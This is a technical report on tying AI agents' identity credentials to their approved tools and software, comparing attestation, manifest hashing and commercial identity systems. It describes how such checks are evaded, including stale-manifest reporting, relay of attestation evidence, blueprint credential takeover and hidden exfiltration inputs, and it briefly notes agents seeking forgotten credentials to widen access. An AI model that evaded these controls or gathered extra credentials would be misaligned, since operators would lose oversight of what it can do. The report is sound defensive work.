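A valid record is easy to copy, so the verifier must also check who is presenting it. Many agents can't prove who they are because they use a bearer token such as an API key, a secret string that works for whoever sends it. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run agents on shared API keys. If five agents share a key, the service they call can't tell which of them sent a request or which tools that agent has.

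A sender-constrained token works only for a program that also holds a particular private key. Two internet standards add this property to OAuth, a widely used system in which an authorisation server gives a program an access token to show to the service it wants to use.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, rely on TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. Usually only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and proves while the connection is being set up that it holds the matching private key. For an agent, the steps are:

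1. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the authorisation server and asks for a token.
2. The server issues a token that contains the SHA-256 hash of the agent's certificate.
3. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the service, using the same certificate, and sends the token.
4. The service hashes the certificate from the connection and rejects the request if the result differs from the hash in the token.

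A thief who copies the token still needs the private key to open a connection with that certificate. The service has to know in advance that its clients use this method, because it must request their certificates before it receives any token.

Some programs, such as those that run inside a web page, cannot easily use client certificates. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for these programs that puts the proof in each request. The client signs a short statement containing the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and the hash of the access token. The service checks that the signing key is the one identified in the token and that the other entries fit the request. It can also store the identifiers and reject any request that reuses one.

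The signed statement leaves out the body of the request. When an agent makes a payment, the statement typically covers the payment service's address but not the amount, which only the encrypted connection protects.

Someone who controls the client can also sign statements with future dates and use them on another computer. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs such statements on a bank computer and takes them elsewhere to avoid the bank's audit controls. The service can prevent this by choosing a recent, unpredictable value, called a nonce, and requiring each statement to include it.

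Neither standard helps if unwanted code runs inside the client. A hardware chip can stop that code from copying the private key, but the code can still request signatures from the chip. If the browser plugin were malicious and ran inside the coding agent's process, its requests would carry valid proofs.

An agent that has gained a browser also passes the check, because it still has its original key. Mihalcea (2026) notes more generally, in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) working draft *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate. Otsuka and colleagues describe the same limit in systems that identify running programs, where the identity "authenticates the container and not the content".

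An organisation may run hundreds of copies of one agent. If they share a private key, the verifier can't tell them apart, even if only one of them has a browser.

### From the record to the configuration

The verifier can next compare the agent's present tools with the approved ones. Under Zhou's rule, it allows access only if the manifests of the two sets have the same hash. This is the first check that detects the browser. The coding agent's present manifest has three entries and the approved one has two, so the hashes differ and the verifier refuses access.

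Zhou proves that an agent with a changed tool set loses access. The proof relies on nobody being able to find two different manifests with the same hash, and it assumes that the verifier hashed the agent's real manifest. The verification procedure takes a list of tools as input but does not specify who supplies it. In a variant that keeps the list private, the agent hashes its own tools and proves that the result matches the certificate.

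### An agent that reports its old manifest

If the plugin also altered the orchestration layer so that it kept sending the old list of two tools, the hash would match. Zhou's threat model allows an attacker to take over agents, but none of the seven attacks in Zhou's end-to-end test involves an agent submitting an outdated manifest.

The same thing can happen by accident. An orchestration layer that builds its manifest at start-up and never refreshes it will report two tools.

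A signature on the manifest doesn't prove what the running agent can do, because altered software can use the agent's own key to sign the old capability list. If the verifier sends a nonce for the agent to include, the signature proves only that the software signed the outdated list recently.

### From the configuration to the running process

The verifier therefore needs information from a component that the agent doesn't control. One option is a component that measures the agent's software from outside and signs the result, producing a report called an attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, requires that the measured software be unable to feed the component false information or use the component's signing key to forge a report.

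Computers can meet these conditions in stages. A program in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, before the bootloader runs. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system in the same way. An operating system could then measure an agent's orchestration layer.

That measurement alone would not reveal the browser, because a plugin can add a tool to the registry without changing the orchestration layer's program file. Zhou raises this objection to BAID, a system that ties an agent's identity to its program code, and to hardware attestation used by itself.

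The measurement and the manifest hash are both needed. The outside component confirms that the orchestration layer is the approved version, and the approved version computes the manifest hash from its live registry. An altered layer fails the measurement, while an unaltered one reports three tools and fails the hash comparison. This still assumes that the approved version computes the hash correctly. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that a trusted computer can certify which program produced an output, but that this guarantee is useful only if the program is correct.

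The other option is to route all tool calls through a gateway, which compares each call with the approved manifest and rejects calls to the browser regardless of which tools the agent reports. Zhou's test gateway, about 520 lines of code, detected a call to an injected tool in under 165 microseconds. But a gateway detects the browser only when the agent first uses it, and cannot detect it at all if the browser runs inside the agent's process and has its own internet connection.

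The four checks don't duplicate one another. Each refuses a case that the other three accept:

| Case | Signature on the record | Proof of possession | Manifest hash | Measurement of the orchestration layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone adds the new browser to the record without approval | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| A thief runs an exact copy of the approved agent with its certificate but not its key | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
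| The agent gains a browser and reports it | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| The agent gains a browser and altered software reports the old manifest | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

### A check that goes stale

An agent can pass all four checks and change a moment later. Suppose the coding agent passes at 9:00 and receives a token that lasts an hour. If it gains the browser at 9:05, it can use the token for another 55 minutes. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

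More frequent checks shorten the time between a change to the agent and its detection. If the verifier checks every hour and the change is equally likely at any moment, the agent keeps its access for 30 minutes on average after the change. With a check every five minutes, the average is two and a half minutes. An agent that adds a tool just after one check and drops it before the next would pass both.

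A nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurement may be older. A component could hash the tool registry when the agent starts at 9:00, store the result, and sign it at noon with a nonce that the verifier has just sent. The report would look new, but its content would be three hours old. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values are still current. Even then, they note, the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the report, so a verifier can only decide how old a report it will accept.

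Mihalcea likewise concludes that repeated attestation cannot fully close the gap, and knows of no current system that can assure a verifier that a machine's configuration will change only in ways the verifier accepts. For AI agents, the draft suggests checking at the most important moments, such as before a payment or a privileged command. The agent would have to use the existing connection to present new evidence of its enabled capabilities, policy settings and permissions. The draft sets this as a requirement but leaves the protocol design to others.

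### Evidence from a different machine

A report can also be recent and accurate but describe the wrong machine. In a relay attack, a compromised program obtains valid evidence from another machine and presents it as its own. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting client applications, distinguishes this from a replay attack, in which someone stores a valid message and sends it again later. A nonce stops a replay because the old message contains an old nonce, but it doesn't stop a relay, where the evidence is new.

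Suppose an organisation runs two copies of the coding agent on separate machines, and only one has gained a browser. The verifier sends a nonce to the changed copy, whose altered software forwards it to the unchanged one. The measuring component on the unchanged copy's machine correctly reports an approved orchestration layer with two tools and signs the report together with the nonce. The changed copy passes the signed report to the verifier, which finds a valid signature, the right nonce and the approved tools.

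To prevent this, the evidence must also identify the connection on which the verifier requested it. Mihalcea lists this link among the draft's security goals and cites a 2026 vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, as an example of what attackers can exploit without it. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a design for certifying which organisation an attested machine belongs to, also treats evidence that contains only a nonce as weak. Stronger designs include data specific to the connection, such as the server's certificate.

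When an agent connects to a service, its evidence could include its public key. If a changed copy of the agent forwarded an unchanged copy's report, the verifier would detect that the key in the report differs from the one the changed copy proved it holds. This works only if every copy has its own private key. If the two copies share a key, the keys match and the verifier accepts the changed copy.

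## What do today's identity systems tie an agent's credential to?

Most identity systems tie an agent's credential to a name and a key or secret, and some also tie it to a running program. Microsoft comes closer to covering tools, because an administrator has to consent to each tool server that an agent uses through Microsoft's management service. Two other designs publish a list of what an agent can do, but the list's accuracy depends on whoever wrote it. The coding agent that gained a browser would therefore keep its credential under most of these systems.

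### How SPIRE recognises a running program

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for giving programs identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Both were made for ordinary cloud software, not for AI agents in particular. Each program that needs an identity, called a workload, gets a name and a document that proves the name, usually a certificate.

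SPIRE consists of a central server, which issues the identities, and a helper program on every machine. The documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it contains no language model. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how the two identify a workload on a machine rented from Amazon:

1. An operator registers the workload on the server. The entry contains its name, the machines it may run on, and one or more properties that the program must have, called selectors.
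2. The helper starts, obtains a document from Amazon that identifies the machine, and sends it to the server.
3. The server checks the document with Amazon and issues the helper a certificate of its own.
4. The helper uses this certificate to fetch the entries for its machine. It then obtains a certificate for each workload listed and stores them all.
5. The workload contacts the helper over a channel that exists only on that machine and asks for its identity.
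6. The helper asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which process is calling, and looks up that process's properties.
7. The helper compares these properties with the entries and gives the workload the matching certificate.

In step 5, the kernel gives the helper the caller's process number, user and group, according to Evertrust, a company that sells certificate management. The workload doesn't present a password, so it no longer needs one secret to fetch its others. The evidence also comes from outside the workload, as a trustworthy measurement requires.

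However, the evidence covers only the selectors the operator chose. An example entry in SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* gives a web application's identity to any process that runs under a certain Unix group on a set of web servers. If an operator registered the coding agent this way, the agent would receive the same certificate before and after it gained the browser, because its group would not have changed.

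Such an entry can also give the agent's identity to its tools. Many MCP servers run as local programs that the agent's software starts, and on Unix a new process normally inherits the user and group of the process that started it. A malicious tool could then contact the helper directly and receive the coding agent's certificate and private key.

Operators can choose stricter selectors. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* includes the ID of the container image (the package that holds a program and the files it needs). Evertrust also mentions a hash of the program file. If the selector is an image ID, an agent rebuilt with a browser in its image would not match the entry, and SPIRE would withhold the certificate until an operator updated the entry. But if the agent reaches a browser through a remote MCP server, or downloads a plugin after it starts, the image stays the same and so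 does the agent's identity.

These conclusions follow from how SPIRE matches selectors. SPIFFE's pages on concepts and registration don't cover an AI agent's tools or what should happen when they change.

The helper stores certificates by entry, so if two copies of an agent on one machine match the same entry, they receive the same certificate and key, and a verifier can't tell them apart.

The second feature is an optional interface through which an approved program can collect identities on behalf of others. In one mode, the approved program supplies the selectors itself and the helper makes no further checks. SPIFFE warns that such a program can impersonate any workload whose identity it can obtain. In a newer, experimental interface, the helper itself checks the workload that the approved program points to.

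Changing an entry takes a single command on the server, and by default each helper checks for new entries every five seconds, so an operator can widen or withdraw an identity quickly. Because changes are this quick, the safety of SPIRE's identities depends on how carefully the organisation reviews entries.

### WIMSE

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group addresses calls between programs across several clouds or companies. Its main credential is a signed token that contains a workload's name and public key. For each request, the workload also signs a short proof with the matching private key, much as in DPoP.

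SPIRE can already issue tokens of this kind, but the option is experimental and off by default. WIMSE lets the system that issues the token decide which program gets which name, so SPIRE uses the same selectors for a token as for a certificate. The token's basic fields do not include a list of tools.

### Microsoft's blueprints

Entra Agent ID gives AI agents accounts in the service many companies use to manage staff logins. These accounts extend an existing account type, the service principal, which represents an application instead of a person. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) recommends checking who controls each account, how it logs in and what it can reach.

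Microsoft Entra ties the credential to a blueprint, the template for a group of agents, and the agent accounts have no credentials of their own. A blueprint can create up to 250 agents in each tenant, which is an organisation's own area within Entra. To act as a particular agent, software uses the blueprint's credential to request a token that names the agent, then exchanges it for a second token that works at a service such as email. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) traces both requests, neither of which contains the agent's model, its tools or a measurement of its software.

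During enrolment, a developer declares on the blueprint which permissions its agents need, and an administrator reviews the list and consents. The declarations give no access by themselves. The administrator can grant a permission to a single agent or to the blueprint, and can also apply access policies to the blueprint that cover every agent made from it. Disabling the blueprint stops all its agents from logging in.

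### How an Entra agent can gain wider rights

The most ordinary route is inheritance, in which a permission that an administrator grants to a blueprint can pass automatically to its agents. Suppose a company creates 40 agents from one blueprint and one of them needs to read calendars. If the administrator grants the blueprint an inheritable calendar permission, the other 39 can read calendars too, even though the administrator may have had only one agent in mind.

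Inherited permissions are also hard to see afterwards. Datadog Security Labs found that Entra adds them when it issues a token and does not show them on the agents that receive them. To find them, a reviewer has to check the blueprint as well as the agent's own entry.

A second route is to add a credential to the blueprint, which lets the attacker log in as every agent made from it. This can cross company boundaries, because a software supplier may publish a blueprint that its customers use to create agents in their own tenants. In a second article in June 2026, Datadog Security Labs demonstrated taking over a privileged agent through such a third-party blueprint. The attacker gains the agent's existing rights without changing the agent, so comparing its tools with its record would reveal nothing wrong. Datadog points out that third-party applications already carried the same risk, but one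 blueprint credential gives access to more identities.

Microsoft blocks agents from holding some powerful roles, including Global Administrator, the role with the widest control over a tenant, but allows others, such as administrator of the Exchange email system. Bertram (2026) reports in *Entra Agent IDs* that the restrictions also cover only part of Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and do not extend to the separate roles that control resources on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

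Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role only for managing agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the security company Silverfort, shows that someone with this role could make themselves the owner of almost any service principal, add a credential and log in as that principal. The flaw probably arose because agents and ordinary applications share the same underlying type of account. Silverfort reported it on 1 March 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out the fix on 9 April.

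Silverfort also found that about 99% of its customers' tenants had at least one service principal with high privileges. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had more than 100 agent identities. Few had assigned the new role to anyone, which limited the damage the flaw could have done. Agent accounts were already common among Silverfort's customers by early 2026, but the figures cover only that group.

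The last route bypasses the agent's own account. According to SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026), an agent may connect to another service using the identity of the person who built it, so a junior employee who talks to the agent can reach whatever its builder can reach. Some agents on Azure share one highly privileged identity across a whole project. In these cases, an accurate Entra record for the agent may still omit much of its authority. SpecterOps sells a product that maps such connections, so it has an interest in the problem, but AppOmni found the same confused-deputy pattern in ServiceNow.

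### What happens when a Microsoft agent gets a new tool

Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, lists an agent's MCP servers in a file called a tooling manifest. According to Microsoft's *Add and manage tools*, a developer can add a server to this file with one command, but the agent gains access to the server only after an administrator consents. Each server corresponds to one permission. If the blueprint already exists, a Global Administrator must run another command to apply the new permissions.

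Of the deployed systems here, this comes closest to tying access to an approved set of tools. If the coding agent's developer added a browser server to its manifest, the agent couldn't use the server until an administrator consented. But the consent applies to the blueprint, so other agents made from it may also get access to the browser.

Consent to a server is broader than consent to its tools. Agent 365's email server, for example, offers several functions. If an administrator approves a server with five tools, the consent Microsoft describes covers the server and does not include a hash of the five tool definitions. Microsoft has made it easier for tools to change in its Copilot assistant. itelio's *Introducing dynamic tool discovery for MCP-based agents and connectors*, a copy of a Microsoft notice to customers, announces that certain Copilot agents can receive updated tools while they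 run, without being republished. Microsoft planned to complete the change by July 2026.

Administrators can be stricter by deactivating a server for the whole organisation, and Microsoft also lets them choose whether agents may find and use new tool integrations without explicit approval. An organisation that wants to hold agents to their enrolment therefore has to check how its own tenant is configured.

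This consent also does not cover every tool. A browser plugin that runs on the agent's own machine and requires no Microsoft token does not need to request access from Entra.

### Google Cloud and Amazon

Google and Amazon both introduced identity services for agents in 2025. Google Cloud's Agent Identity gives each agent on its managed platform a name in the SPIFFE format and a certificate. Google issues and renews the certificate and ties the agent's access tokens to it. Administrators grant permissions to the agent's name as they would to a person's account. The name identifies the deployed agent by details such as its project and region, but doesn't include its model or tools.

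Amazon's version, AgentCore Identity, keeps a directory of agents and stores the credentials they need for outside services in an encrypted vault. When a user asks an agent to read a calendar, Amazon can issue a token that identifies both the agent and the user. The agent presents this token to get the calendar credential stored for that pair. This helps with the confused deputy problem, because an agent working for one user can't get a credential stored for another.

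Both services provide strong evidence of which agent is calling. When introduced, neither made the tool list part of the agent's identity or specified what should happen to that identity when a developer adds a tool.

### Documents that list what an agent can do

In OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, an identity provider such as Google issues a signed token that identifies the user to a website. OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a 2025 proposal that is not an official standard, adds fields for the agent's provider, model, version and capabilities, and for the person who delegated the task.

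It also defines two web addresses that a provider can offer. A service can use the first to ask about an attestation, such as evidence from a hardware chip about the software an agent runs, and the second to look up the agent's capabilities. These resemble the manifest and measurement checks that the coding agent needs to face. But the capabilities are short labels, such as "email:draft", rather than hashes of tool definitions, so a tool could change considerably under the same label. The list in a token also dates from when the provider issued the token. Agentic JWT, a research design, goes further and puts a hash of the agent's instructions, tools and configuration into its identity.

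The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google started and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents made by different companies work together. Each agent publishes an agent card, a document with its name, web address, login methods and skills. A skill describes a service the agent offers to others, such as "plan a trip", not the tools it uses to provide it.

Since 2025 the protocol has allowed an agent's operator to sign the card, though signing is optional. If the coding agent gained a browser and its operator didn't update the card, the signature would stay valid, as with other signed records. If the operator did list a new skill, they could sign the new card without anyone else's approval. A signed card is therefore useful for finding and recognising an agent, but it can't serve as an enrolment record unless a separate authority reviews and signs it.

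### How MCP uses OAuth

MCP's authorisation rules apply mainly to servers reached over the internet, and they are optional even there. A server that requires a login directs the client to an authorisation server. The user logs in and approves a set of scopes, which are named permissions such as "read files", and the client receives an access token. The token must be meant for that particular MCP server, and the server is not allowed to use it elsewhere. Local servers usually take their credentials from the environment of the computer they run on.

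In this arrangement the enrolled party is the client software, and the user who approves it may be an ordinary employee. The token identifies the user, the calling client and the scopes the user granted, but not the agent's model or the tools it has from other servers.

A server that adds a tool may require a new scope for it. The client then has to ask for wider permission, and the user can refuse. If the existing scopes cover the tool, the token keeps working. The server's operator decides whether to require a new scope, so this gives no protection when the operator is the attacker. This design fits Rashidi's test, in which the protocol did not force a new approval after a definition changed.

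### What NIST and Kantara have concluded

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been gathering views on this subject since February 2026, when Booth and colleagues asked in a paper, among other questions, what should happen when an agent gets new tools. The paper drew more than 600 responses.

In August NIST published a first reply, *Back to the Future*, by two of its specialists. *Back to the Future* argues that early users of agents are repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords with agents, relying on API keys that never expire and granting access that is too broad. It recommends a separate identity for each agent and names SPIFFE and OAuth as existing standards to build on, with WIMSE among the newer ones. It also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may look for forgotten credentials to gain more, which is the form of escalation that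 a tool list is least able to show.

The August post suggests a problem with any scheme that requires new approval for every change. Agents often need new data sources or tools in the middle of a task, and NIST expects that people asked to approve each one will stop reading the requests, as some already do with login prompts on their phones. The post favours narrow permissions and temporary credentials as a foundation, and does not propose cancelling a credential when an agent's tools change.

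The second post, published on 27 October, was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), in which Booth and three co-authors set out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these include giving each agent an identity distinct from its user's, keeping its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and recording its actions in a log that it can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, so that text that misleads the model can't widen the agent's permissions.

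Revocable access would let an organisation cut off an agent that has changed, but only after a person or system has detected the change. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet every principle. It plans to test commercial products in its laboratory and publish a practical guide, so these posts describe its intended direction and do not set requirements for products.

The Kantara Initiative reached a similar view from its work on risks to people's digital identities. John Fiske, who chairs its discussion group on the subject, said in a webinar that the group had meant to extend its existing list of risks to AI agents. The group found that agents needed a separate list because there is no standard process for issuing them credentials, they can exist for seconds or indefinitely, and they are easy to copy in large numbers.

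"Identity drift", Kantara's broader term for capability escalation, is one entry on that list. Biometric Update reports two others, identities that remain after an organisation retires an agent and unused credentials that an attacker can find. Drift is different because the right agent is still using the credential. Expiry dates and clean-up of old accounts will not fix it by themselves, since an agent in daily use can renew its credential. Fiske gives no measurement of how common drift is, so the account is useful mainly as a sign that identity specialists recognise the problem.

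### The systems compared

"Not specified" in the last column means that the system's basic rules do not cover the case.

| System | Who enrols the agent | Evidence checked | Resulting key or token | Is the tool set included? | What happens when a tool is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIRE | An operator, who writes a registration entry | The machine's identity, then properties of the running process | Certificate with a private key, or a signed token | No | Not specified; the identity changes only if a selector does |
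| WIMSE | Left to the system that issues the token | Left to the issuer; later, a signed proof with each request | Token tied to a private key | No | Not specified |
| Entra Agent ID | A developer declares permissions and an administrator consents | The blueprint's credential | Access token for one agent | In part: Agent 365 has one permission for each MCP server | A new server needs an administrator's consent; for a new tool on an approved server, it depends on the product and settings |
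| Google Cloud Agent Identity | The developer who deploys the agent | Google's own record of the deployment | Certificate, and access tokens tied to it | No | Not specified |
| Amazon AgentCore Identity | A developer, or the hosting service automatically | Amazon credentials and, where relevant, the user's login | Token for the agent and user, exchanged for stored credentials | No | Not specified |
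| OIDC-A (proposal) | An identity provider | The provider's login checks and an optional attestation | Signed identity token | As short labels | Not specified |
| Signed A2A agent card | The agent's operator | The operator's signature on the card | None; the card describes the agent and how to log in to it | No; it lists skills offered to others | The old card stays valid until the operator replaces it |
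| MCP with OAuth | A user or administrator approves the client | The user's login and the client's identifier | Access token for one MCP server | No; scopes can limit access to tools | The token keeps working unless the server requires a new scope |

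## How can a credential be tied to an exact set of tools?

An organisation can hash the list of approved tools, put the hash in a signed credential, and refuse access whenever the agent's current list gives a different hash. Zhou's design stores the hash in the agent's certificate. Agentic JWT, a proposed extension of OAuth, compares the hashes each time the agent asks for a short-lived token. Both detect a new tool only if the software that reports the agent's current tools is accurate. A proposed extension of MCP instead verifies each tool server's identity and leaves a separate monitor to detect changes in the server's tools.

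### The capability-bound certificate

Zhou extends X.509, the usual format for certificates, with fields that describe what an agent can do. Each certificate contains:

- the agent's identifier, its issuer's identifier and the agent's public key
- the model's provider, name and version
- the tool manifest
- limits on the agent, such as the most sensitive credentials it may use, the models it may run and how often it may make requests
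- a statement of how closely a rerun of the model should match its original output, for later checks on the model
- a start date, an end date and the issuer's signature

Each tool's entry in the manifest has four parts: its identifier *s*, its version *v*, a hash of its code *h* and its permissions *P*. For *n* tools, the manifest hash is

*H*₀ = SHA-256(canonical{(*s*₁, *v*₁, *h*₁, *P*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *v*ₙ, *h*ₙ, *P*ₙ)})

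"Canonical" means that the software sorts the entries and encodes them in one fixed way, so the same tools always produce the same hash. For a closed-source tool, *h* covers only its public description.

When the agent asks for access at a later time *t*, the verifier needs *H*(*t*), the same hash computed over the tools the agent has at that moment. It grants access only if *H*(*t*) = *H*₀. On a laptop, Zhou's software hashed a manifest of ten tools in about 5 microseconds and one of 100 tools in about 52, so computing a new hash for every request adds almost no delay.

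### A toy manifest

Suppose an organisation certifies the coding agent with these two entries:

- code_gen, version 1.4, code hash 3f9a…, may write to the project folder
- unit_test, version 2.1, code hash c07e…, may run code on an isolated machine

Together they give the manifest hash 7b21…, which goes into the certificate. These hashes are placeholders, and a real one has 64 hexadecimal digits. The table shows what the manifest check does after various changes.

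| Change to the agent | Current hash | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The software lists the same two tools in a different order | 7b21… | Accepts |
| The agent gains a web browser | e45d… | Refuses |
| The supplier replaces the code of unit_test but keeps version 2.1 | 90ac… | Refuses |
| Someone lets unit_test connect to the internet | 1f68… | Refuses |
| The agent loses unit_test | b3d7… | Refuses |
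| Someone replaces the model | 7b21… | Accepts |

The manifest check doesn't detect the new model because the hash covers only the tools. The certificate lists the model separately, so the verifier has to make a second comparison.

The rule also refuses an agent that has lost a tool, although losing a tool is not escalation. A single hash can show that two lists differ but not whether one is a subset of the other. To allow removals, the verifier would have to compare the lists entry by entry. Otherwise an agent could lose access to everything because one of its tool servers was briefly offline.

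If an MCP server tailors its tool list to the caller, an agent that acts for many people could also have a different hash for each user. An organisation that wanted one agent to serve both administrators and junior employees would need a certificate for each tool list.

Zhou's formal result is that an agent permanently loses access after a change. The verification procedure doesn't quite achieve this, because it keeps no record of earlier refusals. If the coding agent drops the browser, its hash returns to 7b21… and the old certificate works again. Keeping the agent locked out from the first mismatch until a review requires revoking the certificate.

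### The four phases of verification

Suppose the coding agent asks for a credential that opens the company's code repository. The verifier receives the agent's certificate, the certificates of those above it and a list of the agent's current tools. It then works through four phases and stops at the first failure:

1. It checks the chain of certificates. Each signature must be valid, the chain must start from an authority the verifier trusts, and each holder's limits must fall within those of its issuer.
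2. It hashes the current tools and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
3. It checks that the requested credential is no more sensitive than the agent's limit allows.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked the certificate.

With the browser, the agent passes the first phase and fails the second.

Zhou's pseudocode appears to contain two mistakes in the first phase. It rejects a certificate whose limits fall within its issuer's, which reverses the rule Zhou states and proves elsewhere. It also never verifies the signature on the first certificate in the chain. Developers should follow the written rule and check every signature.

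A complete verifier also has to compare the running model with the certified one, check the certificate's dates and ask for proof of possession, which the four phases leave out. Zhou's prototype compares the models in its tests.

### Keeping part of the manifest private

The verifier needs the whole manifest to recompute the hash. That is fine inside one organisation, but a company whose agent deals with other companies may not want to reveal its tools or model version.

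For such cases Zhou proposes BBS+ signatures. With an ordinary signature, the issuer signs one document, and a verifier must see all of it to check the signature. With BBS+, the issuer signs a list of separate values. The agent can then reveal some of them and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about the rest is true without revealing them. For example, an agent could name its tools and prove that its model version is one of two that the verifier accepts, without revealing which.

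In Zhou's benchmark, an agent revealed six of 16 signed values. Creating the proof took 14.7 milliseconds and checking it took 13.8, compared with about 0.1 for an ordinary certificate. Checking still took 12.3 milliseconds when the agent revealed everything, so most of the time comes from the type of signature and not from hiding values. Zhou gives 50 to 500 milliseconds for a typical tool call, so creating and checking one proof per call, which takes about 28 milliseconds, would add between 6% and 57%. Zhou recommends the method only for requests that need the privacy.

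Hiding the manifest entries also removes some of the protection. The agent hashes its own tools, so altered software could produce a valid proof from the old manifest, and the verifier can't compare the hidden entries with what it knows about the agent.

### What Zhou tested

Zhou built a research assistant from five agents: a coordinator and four specialists for research, analysis, writing and review. The agents made real calls to Claude models. In each run, the system checked all seven tool calls and recorded them in a ledger, a log that makes later edits detectable.

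The system raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs with 630 tool calls, but with that sample the true rate could still be as high as 3.3% of runs. These runs are also weak evidence of how often routine maintenance would interrupt an agent, because nothing appears to have changed the agents' tools during them. Under Zhou's rule, a refusal after a harmless update counts as correct behaviour, not a false alarm.

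The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. That share is small mainly because language models are slow. Writing to the ledger took 91% of the added time. For a single tool call, Zhou measured an extra 0.62 milliseconds, or 0.1% to 1.2% of a typical call. In a separate test with 20 agents and simulated tools, the checks took 30 milliseconds in total, so the added time grew roughly in line with the number of agents.

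Zhou then staged seven attacks, and the system detected all of them:

| Attack | How the system detected it |
|---|---|
| An agent calls a tool it was not approved for | The tool is missing from its manifest |
| An agent runs on a different model | The certificate names another model |
| An agent hands work to a sub-agent that nobody properly certified | The sub-agent has no valid chain of certificates |
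| Someone edits the ledger | The hashes that link its entries no longer match |
| A tool's code changes under the same name | The manifest hash differs |
| An agent delegates further than its limit allows | The new certificate breaks the limit |
| An agent returns text that its declared model did not write | A rerun of the model gives different text |

Five of the seven detections came from the certificate. The ledger and the rerun of the model, which are separate mechanisms, each caught one.

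Zhou ran the same attacks against a system with no security layer, one with OAuth and one with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording what software does. None detected any attack. This was predictable for OAuth, which does not check an agent's tools, its model or how far it may delegate, and has no ledger to tamper with. Zhou did not test any other system that hashes tools, so the results don't show whether Zhou's system is better than its closest rivals.

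Nine further attacks exist only as unit tests, in which a small program feeds the algorithm a prepared bad input and checks that the algorithm rejects it. All nine tests passed. Zhou describes them as checks that the algorithms are correct, not as evidence that they resist real attackers. Six of the attacks resemble ones in the table. The other three are a forged chain of certificates, two agents that pool their credentials to reach something neither may use, and a dispute over which agent caused a problem.

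The same person designed the attacks and the defences, and each attack violated a rule that the software already enforced. The results are good evidence that the software applies its rules correctly and with little overhead, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle an attacker who knows the design and tampers with the list of tools before the software hashes it.

### Who computes the current hash?

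Zhou's design does not settle this, and the tests used two arrangements. With the research assistant, the program that ran the agents loaded a software library that did the checking. Anyone who could alter the program could probably alter the library's input too.

The other arrangement was the test gateway, a proxy between an agent and its tools that runs the check outside the agent's own software. It detected five attacks, including an added tool, changed tool code and a forged certificate, and handled 8,195 calls per second. Like any gateway, it can check only the tools that the agent calls through it.

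### Renewing certificates when tools change

Each approved change to a tool requires a new certificate. Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates would need about 520 new certificates a year, at under 100 microseconds each. Few public tools change that often, judging by the registry studies. But the estimate leaves out the time people spend reviewing the changes, which is the main burden.

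To reduce the work, Zhou suggests approving a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, and using short-lived certificates that renew automatically. Either can weaken the link to what the organisation approved. A range lets in releases that nobody has reviewed, and a certificate can't include the code hash of a future release. Automatic renewal is safe if the issuer renews only unchanged manifests and sends changed ones to a person. If the issuer signs whatever manifest the agent has, the coding agent will get a valid certificate for its browser.

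### Agentic JWT

Goswami (2025), in *Agentic JWT*, proposed adding a hash of the agent's configuration to JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), a common format for signed access tokens. Goswami (2026) sets out the design in *Secure Intent Protocol*, a draft specification for the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, so this does not make it an IETF standard. The first version (2025) was an individual submission, and the June 2026 version expires on 29 December 2026 unless Goswami renews it.

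The hash, called the agent checksum, covers four things:

- the agent's identifier
- its system prompt, the standing instructions that its developer gives the model
- the name, inputs and description of each tool
- settings, which can include the model's name and how much randomness it uses

Since the checksum covers the system prompt, it detects changes to the agent's instructions, which Zhou's manifest hash does not. If someone adds "send a copy of all code to this address" to the coding agent's system prompt, its checksum changes even though its tools have not. However, developers must register the agent again after any edit to the prompt that changes more than spacing or blank lines.

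By default, however, the checksum leaves out each tool's code, so that suppliers can improve a tool without a new registration. If a supplier replaced unit_test with a version that uploads files and kept the description, the default checksum would stay the same. Developers can mark important tools for a "deep" checksum that includes the code. The software first removes comments and standardises the layout, so reformatting the code does not affect the checksum but changing its logic does.

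The default checksum does not cover every input. Frameworks for building agents often add their own inputs to a tool, with names such as "config" and "metadata". The draft's sample code ignores inputs with these names so that a tool has the same checksum in every framework. A supplier could therefore add an input called "metadata" and use it to carry data out, and the default checksum would change only if the tool's description also changed.

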